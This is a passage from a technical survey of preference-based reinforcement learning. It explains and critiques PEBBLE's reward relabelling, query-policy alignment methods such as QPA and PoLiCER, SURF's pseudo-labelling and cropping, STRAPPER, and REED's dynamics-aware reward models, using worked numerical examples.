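To test whether the later questions mattered, Christiano et al. ran a version that asked every question at the beginning of training. A program answered from the true reward, and the number of labels was about the same, but this version performed poorly. The early clips taught the reward model only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated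 the same sequence of shots.

A plausible explanation is that an untrained Pong player misses most balls, so early clips mainly show the difference between missing a ball and returning it. Later the agent returns every ball, and the difference that matters is between a safe return and a winning shot. The agent must have spent a huge number of steps on these volleys, but they didn't correct the reward model because they had no labels. A few labeled comparisons between a volley and a winning shot might have corrected it.

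### PEBBLE and relabelling

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argue in *PEBBLE* that wasting experience also wastes human effort, because a person has to supervise the agent for longer if it needs many steps to learn. Their algorithm therefore trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that can learn from the behaviour of earlier policies.

SAC stores each transition, together with its reward, in a replay buffer. A network called the critic learns the function $Q$ from these transitions, and the policy shifts towards actions with a high $Q$. As in the 2016 algorithm, the estimate of what follows an action assumes the current policy, so transitions collected under earlier policies remain usable.

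The reward stored with each transition comes from the reward model that existed when the agent took the step, so a buffer that spans many updates would mix the scores of many different models. PEBBLE avoids this by relabelling. Every time the reward model changes, it scores all the stored transitions again and overwrites the old rewards, keeping the states and actions as they were. Wirth's algorithm did the same with a simpler, linear reward.

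In the locomotion experiments, the agent paused every 20,000 steps, or roughly 20 episodes, for a feedback session. The algorithm drew pairs of 50-step segments from stored experience, collected answers, fitted the reward model to all the answers so far, and relabelled the buffer. The reward model's loss was the cross-entropy over labelled pairs, as in Christiano's algorithm.

PEBBLE also changes what happens before the first question. A new agent acts randomly, and two clips of a robot twitching on the floor give a person little to choose between. Lee and colleagues therefore let the agent explore for 10,000 steps without any feedback, using a reward for novelty:

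$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s$ among the states in the buffer. The reward is about 0.69 if that neighbour is at distance 2 and about −0.69 if it is at distance 0.5, so the agent moves towards states unlike those it has already visited. The algorithm also divides the reward by its running standard deviation. This unsupervised pre-training gives the person more varied clips to compare. The buffer keeps the exploratory transitions, and relabelling later turns them into training data for the task.

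### One transition through two updates

The numbers in this example are invented. During the exploration phase, a two-legged robot lunges forward in a transition that nobody ever sees. PEBBLE's reward model is a neural network, but in this simplified example it scores a step as a weighted sum of speed and forward lean, both of which equal 1 for this step.

| Moment | Weights on speed and lean | Stored reward | Critic's target |
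|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | No reward model yet | 0.9, for novelty | Not yet training on the task |
| After the first session | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.7 | 20.5 |
| After the second session | 0.6 and −0.5 | 0.1 | 19.9 |

In the first session, a person compares other clips and mostly chooses the faster ones. The new model gives the lunge a reward of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. In the second session, the person rejects several clips in which the robot pitches forward and falls. The weight on lean becomes negative, and the lunge's reward drops to 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The critic's target is the reward plus 0.99 times the value of the next state. If we hold that value at 20, the target falls by 0.6, and the policy becomes less likely to lunge, although the agent has not repeated the movement and nobody has judged it.

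If we delete the transition before the first session and keep the same queries and answers, the weights still go to 0.6 and 0.1 and then to 0.6 and −0.5, because the reward model's loss never included the lunge. The lunge had no effect on the model, although the new answers changed its reward. It could affect the model directly only if the algorithm later drew it for a query, and then it would no longer be unqueried. It can also affect the model indirectly, by changing the policy and therefore the clips available for later queries.

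### What the relabelling experiment compared

Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on a four-legged robot learning to walk, with 1,400 queries and ten runs for each version. Relabelling significantly improved performance, and adding the exploration phase helped the robot learn faster and reach a better final result.

The version without relabelling also kept its old transitions, but with outdated rewards, so the experiment shows only that updating the rewards helps. Measuring the benefit of storing old transitions at all would require a version that discarded them.

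The comparison with Christiano's approach addresses that question more directly, but it changes too many things at once to answer it. Lee and colleagues reimplemented the 2017 method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. With up to 2,100 queries on three locomotion tasks, it did not match PPO trained on the true reward, whereas PEBBLE, with 1,400 queries, matched SAC trained on the true reward. But besides its replay buffer, PEBBLE had an exploration phase and a different rule for choosing queries. When Lee and colleagues added the exploration phase to the on-policy method, its performance improved on two of the three tasks, so reuse cannot explain all of PEBBLE's advantage.

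### Are old trajectories worth a question?

A replay buffer also supplies the clips that people compare. PEBBLE selects the pairs the reward model is most uncertain about, on the assumption that people's answers about those pairs will improve it most. This helped on the four-legged robot task, but did no better than random choice on the simpler walker and cheetah tasks.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the pairs that look most informative often show behaviour the agent has since abandoned. A human's judgement of such a pair may make the reward model more accurate over all possible states but do little to improve the policy, which no longer visits those states. Hu, Li and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment.

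Hu and colleagues' first demonstration is a small navigation task. An agent starts at the point (1, 1) on a plane and has to reach (10, 10), moving at most one unit along each axis per step. A program answers eight queries, each comparing two five-step segments. They ran PEBBLE with random queries, with queries chosen by disagreement between reward models, and with queries drawn from the agent's latest behaviour. Random and disagreement-based selection typically picked segments outside the region where the current policy was moving. The agent learned considerably faster with recent segments. The learned reward also penalised detours more strictly than the true reward, which was the negative distance to the goal.

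They then measured the mismatch on three locomotion tasks by calculating how likely the current policy was to produce the queried segments. For a segment $\sigma$, the log-likelihood of its actions is

$$\log \pi(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Small changes in the policy compound quickly over a segment. If a new policy is 10% less likely to take each of 50 recorded actions, the whole sequence becomes about 200 times less likely. PEBBLE's queries had a low log-likelihood under the current policy. When Hu and colleagues restricted the queries to recent behaviour and changed nothing else, the likelihood and the agent's performance rose substantially. Their full method makes other changes too, so this is their best evidence that misalignment matters.

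Christiano et al.'s on-policy algorithm largely avoids the problem because its clips come from the policy's latest behavior. PEBBLE kept old trajectories, which made it possible to ask people about them.

### QPA

The full method, query-policy alignment (QPA), draws its queries at random from a small buffer of recent trajectories, usually the last ten. PEBBLE's query buffer held 100 in the same experiments. The walker had about 20 episodes between sessions, so 100 trajectories go back five sessions, while ten cover half the time since the last session. QPA needs only one reward model because it does not measure disagreement.

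QPA still trains the policy on old experience, but less of it. It draws half of each training batch from the whole replay buffer and half from the buffer of recent trajectories. If the replay buffer holds 200 trajectories, uniform sampling takes 0.5% of the batch from each. Under QPA's rule, each older trajectory supplies 0.25% and each of the ten recent ones supplies 5.25%, 21 times as much. Once the feedback ends, QPA goes back to uniform sampling.

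QPA's third component cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets out of every labelled pair and gives each one the original pair's label. This is a form of the cropping that SURF introduced. It produces more training examples from each human judgement without using any unqueried trajectories.

Hu and colleagues support the focus on recent behaviour with an error bound. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions that the current policy visits. If the reward model is off by at most $\epsilon$ on average over $d^\pi$, and the critic adds an average error of at most $\alpha$ in learning from that model, then

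$$\lVert Q^\pi_r - \hat Q^\pi_{\hat r} \rVert_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

The left side is the average gap between the true value of the policy's actions and the critic's estimate. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the value. Errors in regions the policy never visits do not appear in the bound, so it seems sensible to use the labels on regions it visits now.

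However, the bound only covers the value of the current policy. To improve, the agent has to compare its usual actions with others, and some of those lead outside $d^\pi$. Hu and colleagues offer the bound as intuition, and it doesn't establish how far from the current policy the reward model needs to be accurate.

Their own illustration raises the same concern. A robot is trying to pick up blocks, and a question about not harming people is a poor one for this stage of training because it doesn't help the robot grasp them. But the robot may later find a faster way to move the blocks that endangers someone, and a reward model fitted only to comparisons of grasps would not have been trained to penalise it.

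### How much QPA gained

The main experiments covered six locomotion and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. A program answered the queries, and all methods received the same number of answers. The table gives average final scores and standard deviations for some of the tasks. Scores for the door and drawer tasks are success rates.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA | SAC with true reward |
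|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 672 ± 129 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 79 ± 89 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 65% ± 43 | 92% |
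| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 84% ± 15 | 100% |

The strongest evidence for QPA comes from the walker, where it scored 672 with 60 queries and PEBBLE scored only 571 with 150. The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On the quadruped, the gap of 179 points is smaller than the spread of either method's scores, and on the robot-arm tasks the averages differ by only five to seven percentage points. PEBBLE's result on the door task is consistent with four runs that almost always succeeded and one that always failed, so a single run could account for much of a difference this size. On the humanoid, neither method learned much from 5,000 queries.

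When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer, performance on the locomotion tasks declined. They argue that random draws find regions of high reward only by chance, even though older and more varied clips might reveal them. A query buffer of 50 trajectories removed the method's advantage on the quadruped's running task. Shrinking the buffer to five did not always help, possibly because the two clips in a query are then so alike that comparing them provides little information.

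They also varied the share of recent experience in policy training. Performance fell when recent transitions got no extra weight, and stayed close to the 50% result when 80% of the batch came from the recent buffer. They did not try 100%, so this experiment also doesn't show how the policy performs when it trains without old trajectories.

On the cheetah, two of the researchers answered 100 queries, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The test also exposed a weakness in the program that had answered the other queries. Because it compared only forward speed, it chose a cheetah sliding forward on its back over one standing still, whereas a person would normally choose the opposite.

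In some tasks, including the quadruped ones, QPA at first learned faster than SAC with the true reward, but its progress stalled after the last feedback session. When feedback continued throughout training, QPA often stayed ahead, and on the running task it reached a higher score. One explanation is that a reward model fitted to recent behaviour goes out of date as soon as the behaviour changes, and then needs new feedback to remain useful.

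### PoLiCER and the cost of staying close

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, agree that misalignment is a problem but find a flaw in the proposed solution. Their method, PoLiCER, favours queries that are likely under the current policy.

A trajectory is a poor choice to ask a human about if the agent would no longer behave that way, and its age is only a rough guide to this. Older trajectories are usually less likely under the current policy, but there are exceptions. If a robot returns to a gait that it used 50 episodes ago, a trajectory from that time may again be typical of its behaviour. QPA would exclude it because it is not among the last ten, while a rule based on likelihood could select it. A large policy update can also make even a recent trajectory unrepresentative.

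Heo and colleagues found that choosing queries only by their closeness to the current policy makes the guidance too local. The reward model overfits to early feedback, and the agent then overestimates future reward (overestimation bias).

Early answers can dominate a reward model's training. Suppose a person gives ten answers in each of ten sessions, and after every session the reward model trains for the same number of further steps on random draws from all the answers so far. The first ten answers supply all the training after the first session, half after the second and a third after the third. Over the ten sessions they account for about 29% of the training, and the last ten for 1%. If every session also covers only a narrow range of behaviour, the first answers describe little more than an unskilled agent's attempts. On Atari, Christiano et al. (2017) keep only the latest 3,000 labels,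 which reduces this imbalance.

An overestimate can also sustain itself. If the reward model scores a movement too highly, the critic learns a high value for it and the policy does it more often. Aligned queries then show the person pairs of clips that both contain the movement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same amount to both clips' total rewards doesn't change the predicted preference, so the person's answers may never reveal the error.

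PoLiCER addresses this problem by resetting the reward model and its associated Q-function. It uses the critic's outputs to time the resets instead of following a fixed schedule. In general, resetting a network means replacing some or all of its learned parameters with fresh starting values. If the algorithm keeps the human answers, it can then fit the early and late ones together, without the extra influence that the early ones had built up. Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperforms existing preference-based methods on a range of locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

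Other researchers widen the choice of queries instead. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that explores neglected regions near the current policy and mixes typical trajectories with unfamiliar ones in its queries, on the reasoning that errors just outside familiar behaviour misdirect the next policy update. *DAPPER* (2025) compares the current policy with a past one in each query, and uses a learned discriminator to favour past policies that are easier to tell apart from the current one. The old behaviour provides a contrast, which also addresses the problem of near-identical clips in a very small buffer.

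### What an old trajectory is worth

An off-policy trajectory can therefore be useful for training the policy even when it is not worth asking a person about. Training on it takes no human time, and relabelling keeps its reward up to date. QPA reduces the influence of such trajectories but still draws half of each batch from the whole buffer. Asking a person about an old trajectory takes the same few seconds as asking about a recent one, and QPA's experiments suggest that asking about the recent one is usually more useful.

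PoLiCER's finding qualifies this. Heo and colleagues kept the aligned queries but changed how the reward model and critic recover from a narrow set of answers. The reward model needs a range of comparisons because it has to score what the agent might do next as well as what it does now. A past trajectory is worth asking about when it supplies a contrast that recent ones lack.

The two uses also depend on each other. Relabelling applies the newest reward model to the entire buffer, including behaviour that people judged long ago or never. The more narrowly the queries focus on the current policy's behaviour, the more those rewards depend on early answers or extrapolation. In QPA, half of each batch comes from the whole buffer, where most of the transitions may lie outside the region that its error bound covers. Giving recent transitions extra weight limits the damage if the rewards outside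 that region are wrong, but it cannot correct them. In PEBBLE and QPA, that requires further answers, because their reward models learn only from answers.

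## SURF: training on the reward model's own predictions

SURF, which Park and colleagues built on PEBBLE in 2022, adds unqueried pairs from the replay buffer to the reward model's loss. It uses the reward model's own predictions as labels for these pairs.

The method comes from image recognition. In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to sort small photographs into ten categories, with four labelled examples of each. The classifier predicted the category of every unlabelled photograph, and if the prediction was confident, the algorithm trained the classifier to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy. The error rate was about 11%, compared with about 65% for a classifier trained on the 40 labelled photographs alone.

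### One training step

At each feedback session, SURF draws a pool of unqueried pairs uniformly at random from the replay buffer. It then trains the reward model by repeating these steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled pairs, and a batch of unqueried pairs that is $\mu$ times as large.
2. Predict the preference for each unqueried pair and take the likelier answer as its pseudo-label.
3. Keep the pair only if the predicted probability of that answer exceeds the confidence threshold $\tau$.
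4. Crop both segments of every pair to a slightly shorter stretch of time.
5. Adjust the reward model to fit the human answers and the pseudo-labels on the cropped segments.

Write $\ell(p, y) = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$ for the cross-entropy penalty on one pair. Let $q$ be the predicted probability that the first segment of an unqueried pair is better, and let $p$ be the same prediction after cropping. The pseudo-label $\hat y$ is 1 if $q$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The full objective is

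$$L(\hat r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\big[\ell(p, y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{unqueried}}\big[\mathbf{1}[\max(q, 1-q) > \tau]\; \ell(p, \hat y)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the pseudo-labelled part.

Park and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\mu$ to 4. The threshold was 0.999 for the cheetah and two robot-arm tasks (opening a window and sweeping an object into a hole), and 0.99 for all other tasks. The pool held 10 unqueried pairs per labelled pair when the budget was 1,000 queries or more, and 100 when the budget was smaller. The walker had a budget of 100 queries in sessions of ten, so each session came with about 1,000 unqueried pairs.

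Suppose the reward model assigns totals of 31 and 26 to two 60-step clips of the walker. A lead of five points means a predicted probability of 0.993 that the first clip is preferred, so the pair passes a threshold of 0.99 but fails one of 0.999. After cropping to 50 steps, the totals might be 25.6 and 21.4. The lead is then 4.2 and the probability is 0.985, so the loss against a label of 1 is a small 0.015.

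These thresholds are less strict than they sound. A probability of 0.99 requires a lead of about 4.6 in total reward, and 0.999 requires about 6.9. Park and colleagues limited the reward for each step to between −1 and 1, so over 60 steps an average lead of 0.08 or 0.12 per step is enough. The Bradley-Terry model sums the rewards across steps, so small differences in the same direction soon add up to a near-certain prediction.

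### What a pseudo-label does to the reward model

To see how a label changes the model, let $d$ be the difference in total reward between the two segments, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. The chain rule gives the gradient of the penalty with respect to $d$:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial d} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{\partial p}{\partial d} = \frac{p-y}{p(1-p)}\cdot p(1-p) = p - y$$

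Training moves $d$ against the gradient, so each pair pushes its reward difference by an amount proportional to $y - p$.

| Label | Predicted probability | Push on the reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Person picks the first segment | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Person picks the second segment | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Soft pseudo-label of 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Hard pseudo-label of 1 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| Hard pseudo-label of 1 | 0.999 | +0.001 |

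SURF uses hard pseudo-labels, which round the model's predicted probability $p$ to 0 or 1. Training on them pushes the model further towards whichever answer it already rated more likely. This push comes entirely from the rounding, because the person has provided no new information. A soft pseudo-label would set the label $y$ equal to $p$, so training on it would leave the model unchanged.

*FixMatch* and SURF both relate training on a model's own predictions to entropy minimisation, which rewards a model for making confident predictions on unlabelled data. This suits photographs, because nearly all of them belong to one category. But two clips from the same agent may be equally good, in which case the correct prediction is 0.5. The threshold excludes such pairs as long as the model's prediction for them is near 0.5.

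Much of the effect of pseudo-labels may also be harmless but useless. A reward model can fit every pseudo-label by scaling up all its rewards by the same factor, which makes each prediction more confident but doesn't change the order of any two equally long trajectories. A pseudo-label matters only when it changes some rewards relative to others.

Suppose a simplified reward model scores a walker's clip by a weighted sum of speed and forward lean. A person has compared clips that differed in speed but hardly in lean, and the weights are 1 for speed and 0 for lean. In a pair the person has not judged, the first clip leads by 5 on speed and by 2 on lean, so the model predicts with probability 0.993 that the person would prefer it. Training on that prediction as the label pushes the difference between the two scores up by 0.0067. The push on each weight is 0.0067 times the first clip's lead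 on that feature, or about 0.033 for speed and 0.013 for lean. The weight on lean becomes positive, although the person has expressed no preference about lean.

SURF assumes that features which occur together deserve similar credit. If the fast clips in the buffer also happen to show the walker leaning into its stride, SURF learns to prefer leaning without asking the person about it. This lets it rank two equally fast clips correctly if she likes leaning, but gives it a wrong preference if she dislikes it. Only she can confirm whether the assumption holds.

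### A hundred confident labels

The rounding is safe only if the confident predictions are accurate enough. Suppose the model accepts 100 pairs, each with a confidence of 0.99, and is right about 95 of them. It has made five mistakes, where a confidence of 0.99 implies about one.

If a person judged all 100 pairs, the 95 correct predictions would each push the model towards more confidence by 0.01, or 0.95 in total. The five mistakes would each push the other way by 0.99, or 4.95 in total. The net push is −4, so the person's labels would make the model less confident. The pseudo-labels each push by +0.01, or +1 in total, which moves the model in the wrong direction.

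The loss would not show this. If the model's confidence on all 100 pairs rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the average loss against the pseudo-labels falls from 0.010 to 0.001, but the average loss against the person's real preferences rises from 0.24 to 0.35. The latter would be lowest, at 0.20, if the model's confidence matched its true accuracy of 0.95. In practice, confidence does not change in the same way on every pair, and SURF recomputes the pseudo-labels at every step, so a wrong pseudo-label disappears if other training changes the prediction.

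Sohn and colleagues measured this kind of error on one set of 250 labelled photographs.

| Threshold | Unlabelled photographs accepted | Wrong labels among those accepted | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 5.40% | 5.87% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

SURF concludes that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. But at a threshold of 0.99, the classifier gave every accepted label at most a 1% chance of being wrong, and about 2% were wrong, so it was overconfident even at the end of successful training.

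Checking a preference model in the same way would take many human answers. To tell an accuracy of 99% from one of 95%, a designer could ask a person about 100 pairs on which the model is confident and count the model's mistakes. This test works quite well, because a model that is only 95% accurate would have less than a 4% chance of making one mistake or none. But it takes 100 answers, as many as the walker experiment allowed in total. Park and colleagues had a program that could have answered in place of a person, but their results concern the agent's performance, not the accuracy of the accepted labels.

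### How an early error confirms itself

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) use the term "confirmation bias" to describe how a network that trains on its own mistakes becomes more confident in them and then tends to resist correction.

In the walker example, this effect can spread from pair to pair. Suppose the first clip in a second unqueried pair leads by 4.5 on speed and 2 on lean. With a weight of 1 on speed and 0 on lean, the predicted probability is 0.989, just below the threshold of 0.99. Once pseudo-labels from pairs like the earlier one have raised the weight on lean to 0.3, the weighted lead is 5.1 and the probability is 0.994. The pair now passes the threshold because of those earlier pseudo-labels, and its own pseudo-label raises the weight on lean further.

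The policy adds a second feedback loop. It fills the buffer with fast, leaning clips, and SURF draws its next unqueried pairs from that buffer. This loop resembles the self-sustaining overestimates that PoLiCER tries to correct.

When a person rejects a clip that the model favoured with probability 0.99, her answer pushes the model as hard as 99 pseudo-labels at that confidence. But she may never see the pair, because SURF trains three reward models and selects the pairs on which they disagree most for a person to judge. Errors that all three models share are therefore the most likely to last. If all three have drifted towards rewarding lean, for example, they agree on the pair, and it is unlikely to be selected.

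Arazo and colleagues found that the bias gets worse when true labels are scarce. With 4,000 labelled photographs, simple pseudo-labelling had an error of 11.4%, and blending pairs of images and their labels during training reduced this to 7.2%. With 500 labels, the error was 32.1% even with blending, and only about one image in each batch of 100 had a true label. They improved the results by requiring a minimum number of true labels in each batch.

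SURF similarly limits the influence of unqueried pairs. With a batch ratio of 4, one pair in five in each batch has a human answer, even if the pool contains 100 unqueried pairs for each labelled one. The objective also averages the loss over labelled and unqueried pairs separately, so a bigger pool does not reduce the weight of the human answers.

### What cropping adds

SURF crops both the labelled pairs and the unqueried ones. It starts from 60-step segments, picks a length between 45 and 55 steps, and cuts a piece of that length from a random position in each segment. The label stays the same. One judged pair can produce 1,441 different cropped pairs, but these overlap so heavily that they provide far less information than 1,441 separate human answers would.

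Both crops must have the same length, because the model compares total rewards. If every step earned 0.1 points, a 55-step crop would total one point more than a 45-step crop, and the model would predict a 0.73 probability that the longer crop is preferred, based only on its length.

Without cropping, a reward model can fit a preference by assigning the entire difference in predicted reward to a few steps at the start of one clip. Cropping plausibly helps because a crop can leave those steps out, so the model has to spread the credit over behaviour that persists throughout the clip.

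When a brief event decides the preference, most of the crops can miss it. Suppose a robot arm carries a glass for 60 steps but drops it at step 58, so the person prefers the other clip. A 50-step crop can start at any of 11 steps, and eight of those crops end before the glass falls. Those eight show the arm carrying the glass successfully but are still labeled as worse.

For unqueried pairs, cropping also changes the gradient. The pseudo-label comes from the whole pair and the prediction from the cropped pair, and the two usually differ. In the worked example above, the gradient on the cropped pair is 0.015, about twice what it would have been on the whole pair. With cropping, even a soft label would have an effect, because it would pull the prediction for the cropped pair towards the prediction for the whole pair.

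*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) tested how much such alterations matter. A teacher network produced soft labels for unlabelled images, and a student network learned from them. An exact copy of the teacher would receive no training signal, so the researchers added noise by distorting the student's images and randomly switching off parts of the student. With 1.3 million unlabelled images, the student reached an accuracy of 83.9%, against 83.3% for a network trained without unlabelled data. Without the noise, the student reached 83.2%. With 130 million images, a student trained without noise still gained 0.3 points over its baseline, compared with 1.1 points for the full method. The researchers suspect that the smaller gain comes from the randomness of training.

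### The experiments

Park and colleagues tested SURF on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-world and on the walker, cheetah and quadruped from the DeepMind Control Suite. They ran each method five times. A scripted teacher used the true reward to answer every query.

SURF outperformed PEBBLE on all six robot-arm tasks with the same number of queries, and on four of them it matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. It also outperformed PEBBLE on the three locomotion tasks, which used 100 or 1,000 queries. In a separate test using only camera images, a walker trained with SURF and 200 queries performed about as well as one trained on the true reward.

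The most striking comparison is on a window-opening task, where SURF matched the performance of training on the true reward with 400 queries and PEBBLE did so with 2,500. Park and colleagues took PEBBLE's figure from the original PEBBLE paper, which reports a budget that was enough but not necessarily the minimum, so PEBBLE might have succeeded with somewhat fewer. But when both methods had 400 queries, PEBBLE was far behind.

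They examined the settings on the walking task, using 100 queries except where they varied that number.

| Setting | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | 50, 100, 200, 400 | SURF ahead of PEBBLE at every value, most clearly at 50 and 100 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.999 | Worse at 0.95, otherwise little difference |
| Unlabelled batch ratio | 1, 2, 4, 7 | Slightly worse at 7 |
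| Loss weight | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | More room for improvement than the other settings |

The larger gain with few queries is what one would expect from an added assumption, which matters less as real answers accumulate.

The two values that did worse, a threshold of 0.95 and a ratio of 7, are the defaults in *FixMatch*. Park and colleagues suggest that a choice between two answers needs a higher threshold than a choice among many categories. Another reason is that the model accepts more doubtful pairs at 0.95, and the gradient from each wrong label can be up to five times as large as at 0.99.

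The SURF paper attributes the drop in performance at a ratio of 7 to overfitting on the unlabelled data. A larger unlabelled batch makes the model go through the same pool more often, though it doesn't increase the total weight of the pseudo-labels, because the objective averages over them. Sohn and colleagues saw their classifier overfit to its own pseudo-labels when it made them from unaltered images, and SURF likewise makes its pseudo-labels from uncropped segments.

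All this tuning relied on the true reward. A designer using feedback from a real person would have to choose between 0.99 and 0.999 without it.

The simulated teacher also suited SURF. Its error rate is zero in the run commands that Park and colleagues published with their code, so it always prefers the better clip, and a correct pseudo-label can be treated as certain. It compares clips by their total reward, so cropping a few steps from either end usually doesn't change its preference. A person who sometimes answers carelessly would not justify that certainty, and the preference of a person who cares about one moment could change if that moment were cropped out.

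### Unqueried pairs or better use of the answers

SURF adds pseudo-labels and cropping at once, and only the pseudo-labels depend on unqueried pairs. Park and colleagues separated the two on the walker with 100 queries by running four versions:

| | No cropping | Cropping |
|---|---|---|
| **No pseudo-labels** | PEBBLE, the weakest | Better than PEBBLE, from the labelled pairs alone |
| **Pseudo-labels** | Better than PEBBLE, from the unqueried pairs | Full SURF, the best |

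Pseudo-labels without cropping significantly improved both learning speed and final performance. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper that unqueried trajectories can improve a reward model. Cropping without pseudo-labels also helped, though it used no unqueried pairs. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test on opening a window with 400 queries and on hammering a nail with 10,000.

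So unjudged data doesn't account for the whole reduction from 2,500 queries to 400. An algorithm that discarded every unqueried pair would have achieved some of it. Park and colleagues present the four versions as learning curves and don't say how much each part contributed. The contributions wouldn't simply add up to the total gain anyway, because full SURF also crops the unqueried pairs.

Other forms of augmentation were less useful than cropping. Multiplying the recorded states by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 still improved on PEBBLE, but adding random noise made performance worse. Neither helped when combined with cropping.

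The published commands give another reason to doubt the comparison with PEBBLE. For the walker, they set "reward_update" to 1,000 for SURF and 50 for PEBBLE, and for the hammer, to 20 and 10. Judging by its name, this setting controls how much the reward model trains after each session. The commands cover only PEBBLE and full SURF, so they don't show which value the two intermediate versions used.

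This could matter because pseudo-labels have little effect at first. While the model is undecided about the labelled pairs, each human answer has up to 50 times the effect of a pseudo-label at 0.99. The effects become comparable only once the model has fitted the human answers to a similar confidence. Longer training gives the pseudo-labels time to affect the model, but it also changes the model without them. A run of PEBBLE with the setting at 1,000 would show how much of SURF's advantage on the walker comes from extra training.

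### Similar clips with opposite labels

Kang, He and colleagues (2023) partly checked the pseudo-labelling result in *STRAPPER*. They added pseudo-labels to PEBBLE and, with three runs per method, again found an improvement on the walker with 100 queries and on the quadruped with 1,000.

Kang and colleagues also question the idea that similar clips should get the same label. In their example, one car drives straight and avoids a pedestrian, a second drives almost identically but hits the pedestrian, and a third weaves about but hits nobody. A person prefers the first car to the third and the third to the second. The two straight drives are nearly the same sequence of states, yet they get opposite labels when each is compared with the third. The researchers call this the similarity trap.

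Pseudo-labels help little in such cases. A model that has not yet learned to detect the collision will assign a probability near 0.5 to the pair of straight drives. SURF's threshold then excludes the pair, and training continues on pairs that are already easy for the model. Kang and colleagues call this "the rich get richer", a phrase from earlier work on semi-supervised learning.

Kang and colleagues' experiments support the concern indirectly. They tried three methods that train the model to give the same answer after the states are randomly scaled by up to half a per cent. All three matched or beat plain pseudo-labelling in the locomotion tasks but did poorly in the robot-arm tasks. They think the problem is more common in the robot-arm tasks because a slightly misplaced gripper can ruin an attempt, while a slightly different stride rarely matters. They did not count how often such pairs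 occur. They also did not test cropping, SURF's own augmentation, in this comparison, so the result doesn't show that it fails on robot arms. Park and colleagues found that cropping helped in two robot-arm tasks.

*STRAPPER* responds by making the model more decisive. For each pair, the algorithm subtracts a second penalty, which it computes with the label of an unrelated pair. If $\bar y$ is the average label in the dataset, the average gradient becomes

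$$(p - y) - (p - \bar y) = \bar y - y$$

With segments in random order, $\bar y$ is about 0.5. A hard label now pushes by 0.5 in its own direction however confident the model is, whereas in SURF the push shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. A predicted probability of 0.6, used as a soft label, produces a push of 0.1 towards certainty, where the ordinary loss would produce none.

This method matched or outperformed SURF in the robot-arm tasks but did worse in the locomotion tasks. Kang and colleagues suggest that where small differences rarely cause failure, the extra decisiveness reduces exploration without bringing any benefit. When they added errors to the scripted teacher's answers on the walker, PEBBLE with ordinary pseudo-labels remained unstable, so using unqueried pairs did not reliably make up for the errors.

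## Learning the structure of the environment: REED and action distance

SURF trains the reward model on guesses about what a person would prefer, but unqueried trajectories can also train it without such guesses. A reward model can be viewed as an encoder, which turns a state and an action into a list of numbers called an embedding, followed by a last layer that turns the embedding into a reward. The encoder can learn from every stored transition by predicting what happens next, which the transition already records. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. The last layer still needs human labels.

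### Predicting the next state

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, call their version REED, for "Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics", and add it to PEBBLE. One small network $f_s$ embeds the state and another, $f_a$, embeds the action. A third combines them, and a single linear layer $g$ predicts the embedding of the next state:

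$$z_t = f_{sa}\big(f_s(s_t), f_a(a_t)\big), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = g(z_t)$$

Because $g$ is so simple, $z_t$ must already contain most of the information about what happens next. A separate linear layer computes the reward from $z_t$, and its output is limited to between −1 and 1.

To score a prediction, REED projects the predicted and actual embeddings of the next state to shorter vectors, $\hat y_{t+1}$ and $y_{t+1}$, and compares their directions. Metcalf and colleagues tested two losses:

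$$L_{\text{distillation}} = -\cos(\hat y_{t+1}, y_{t+1})$$

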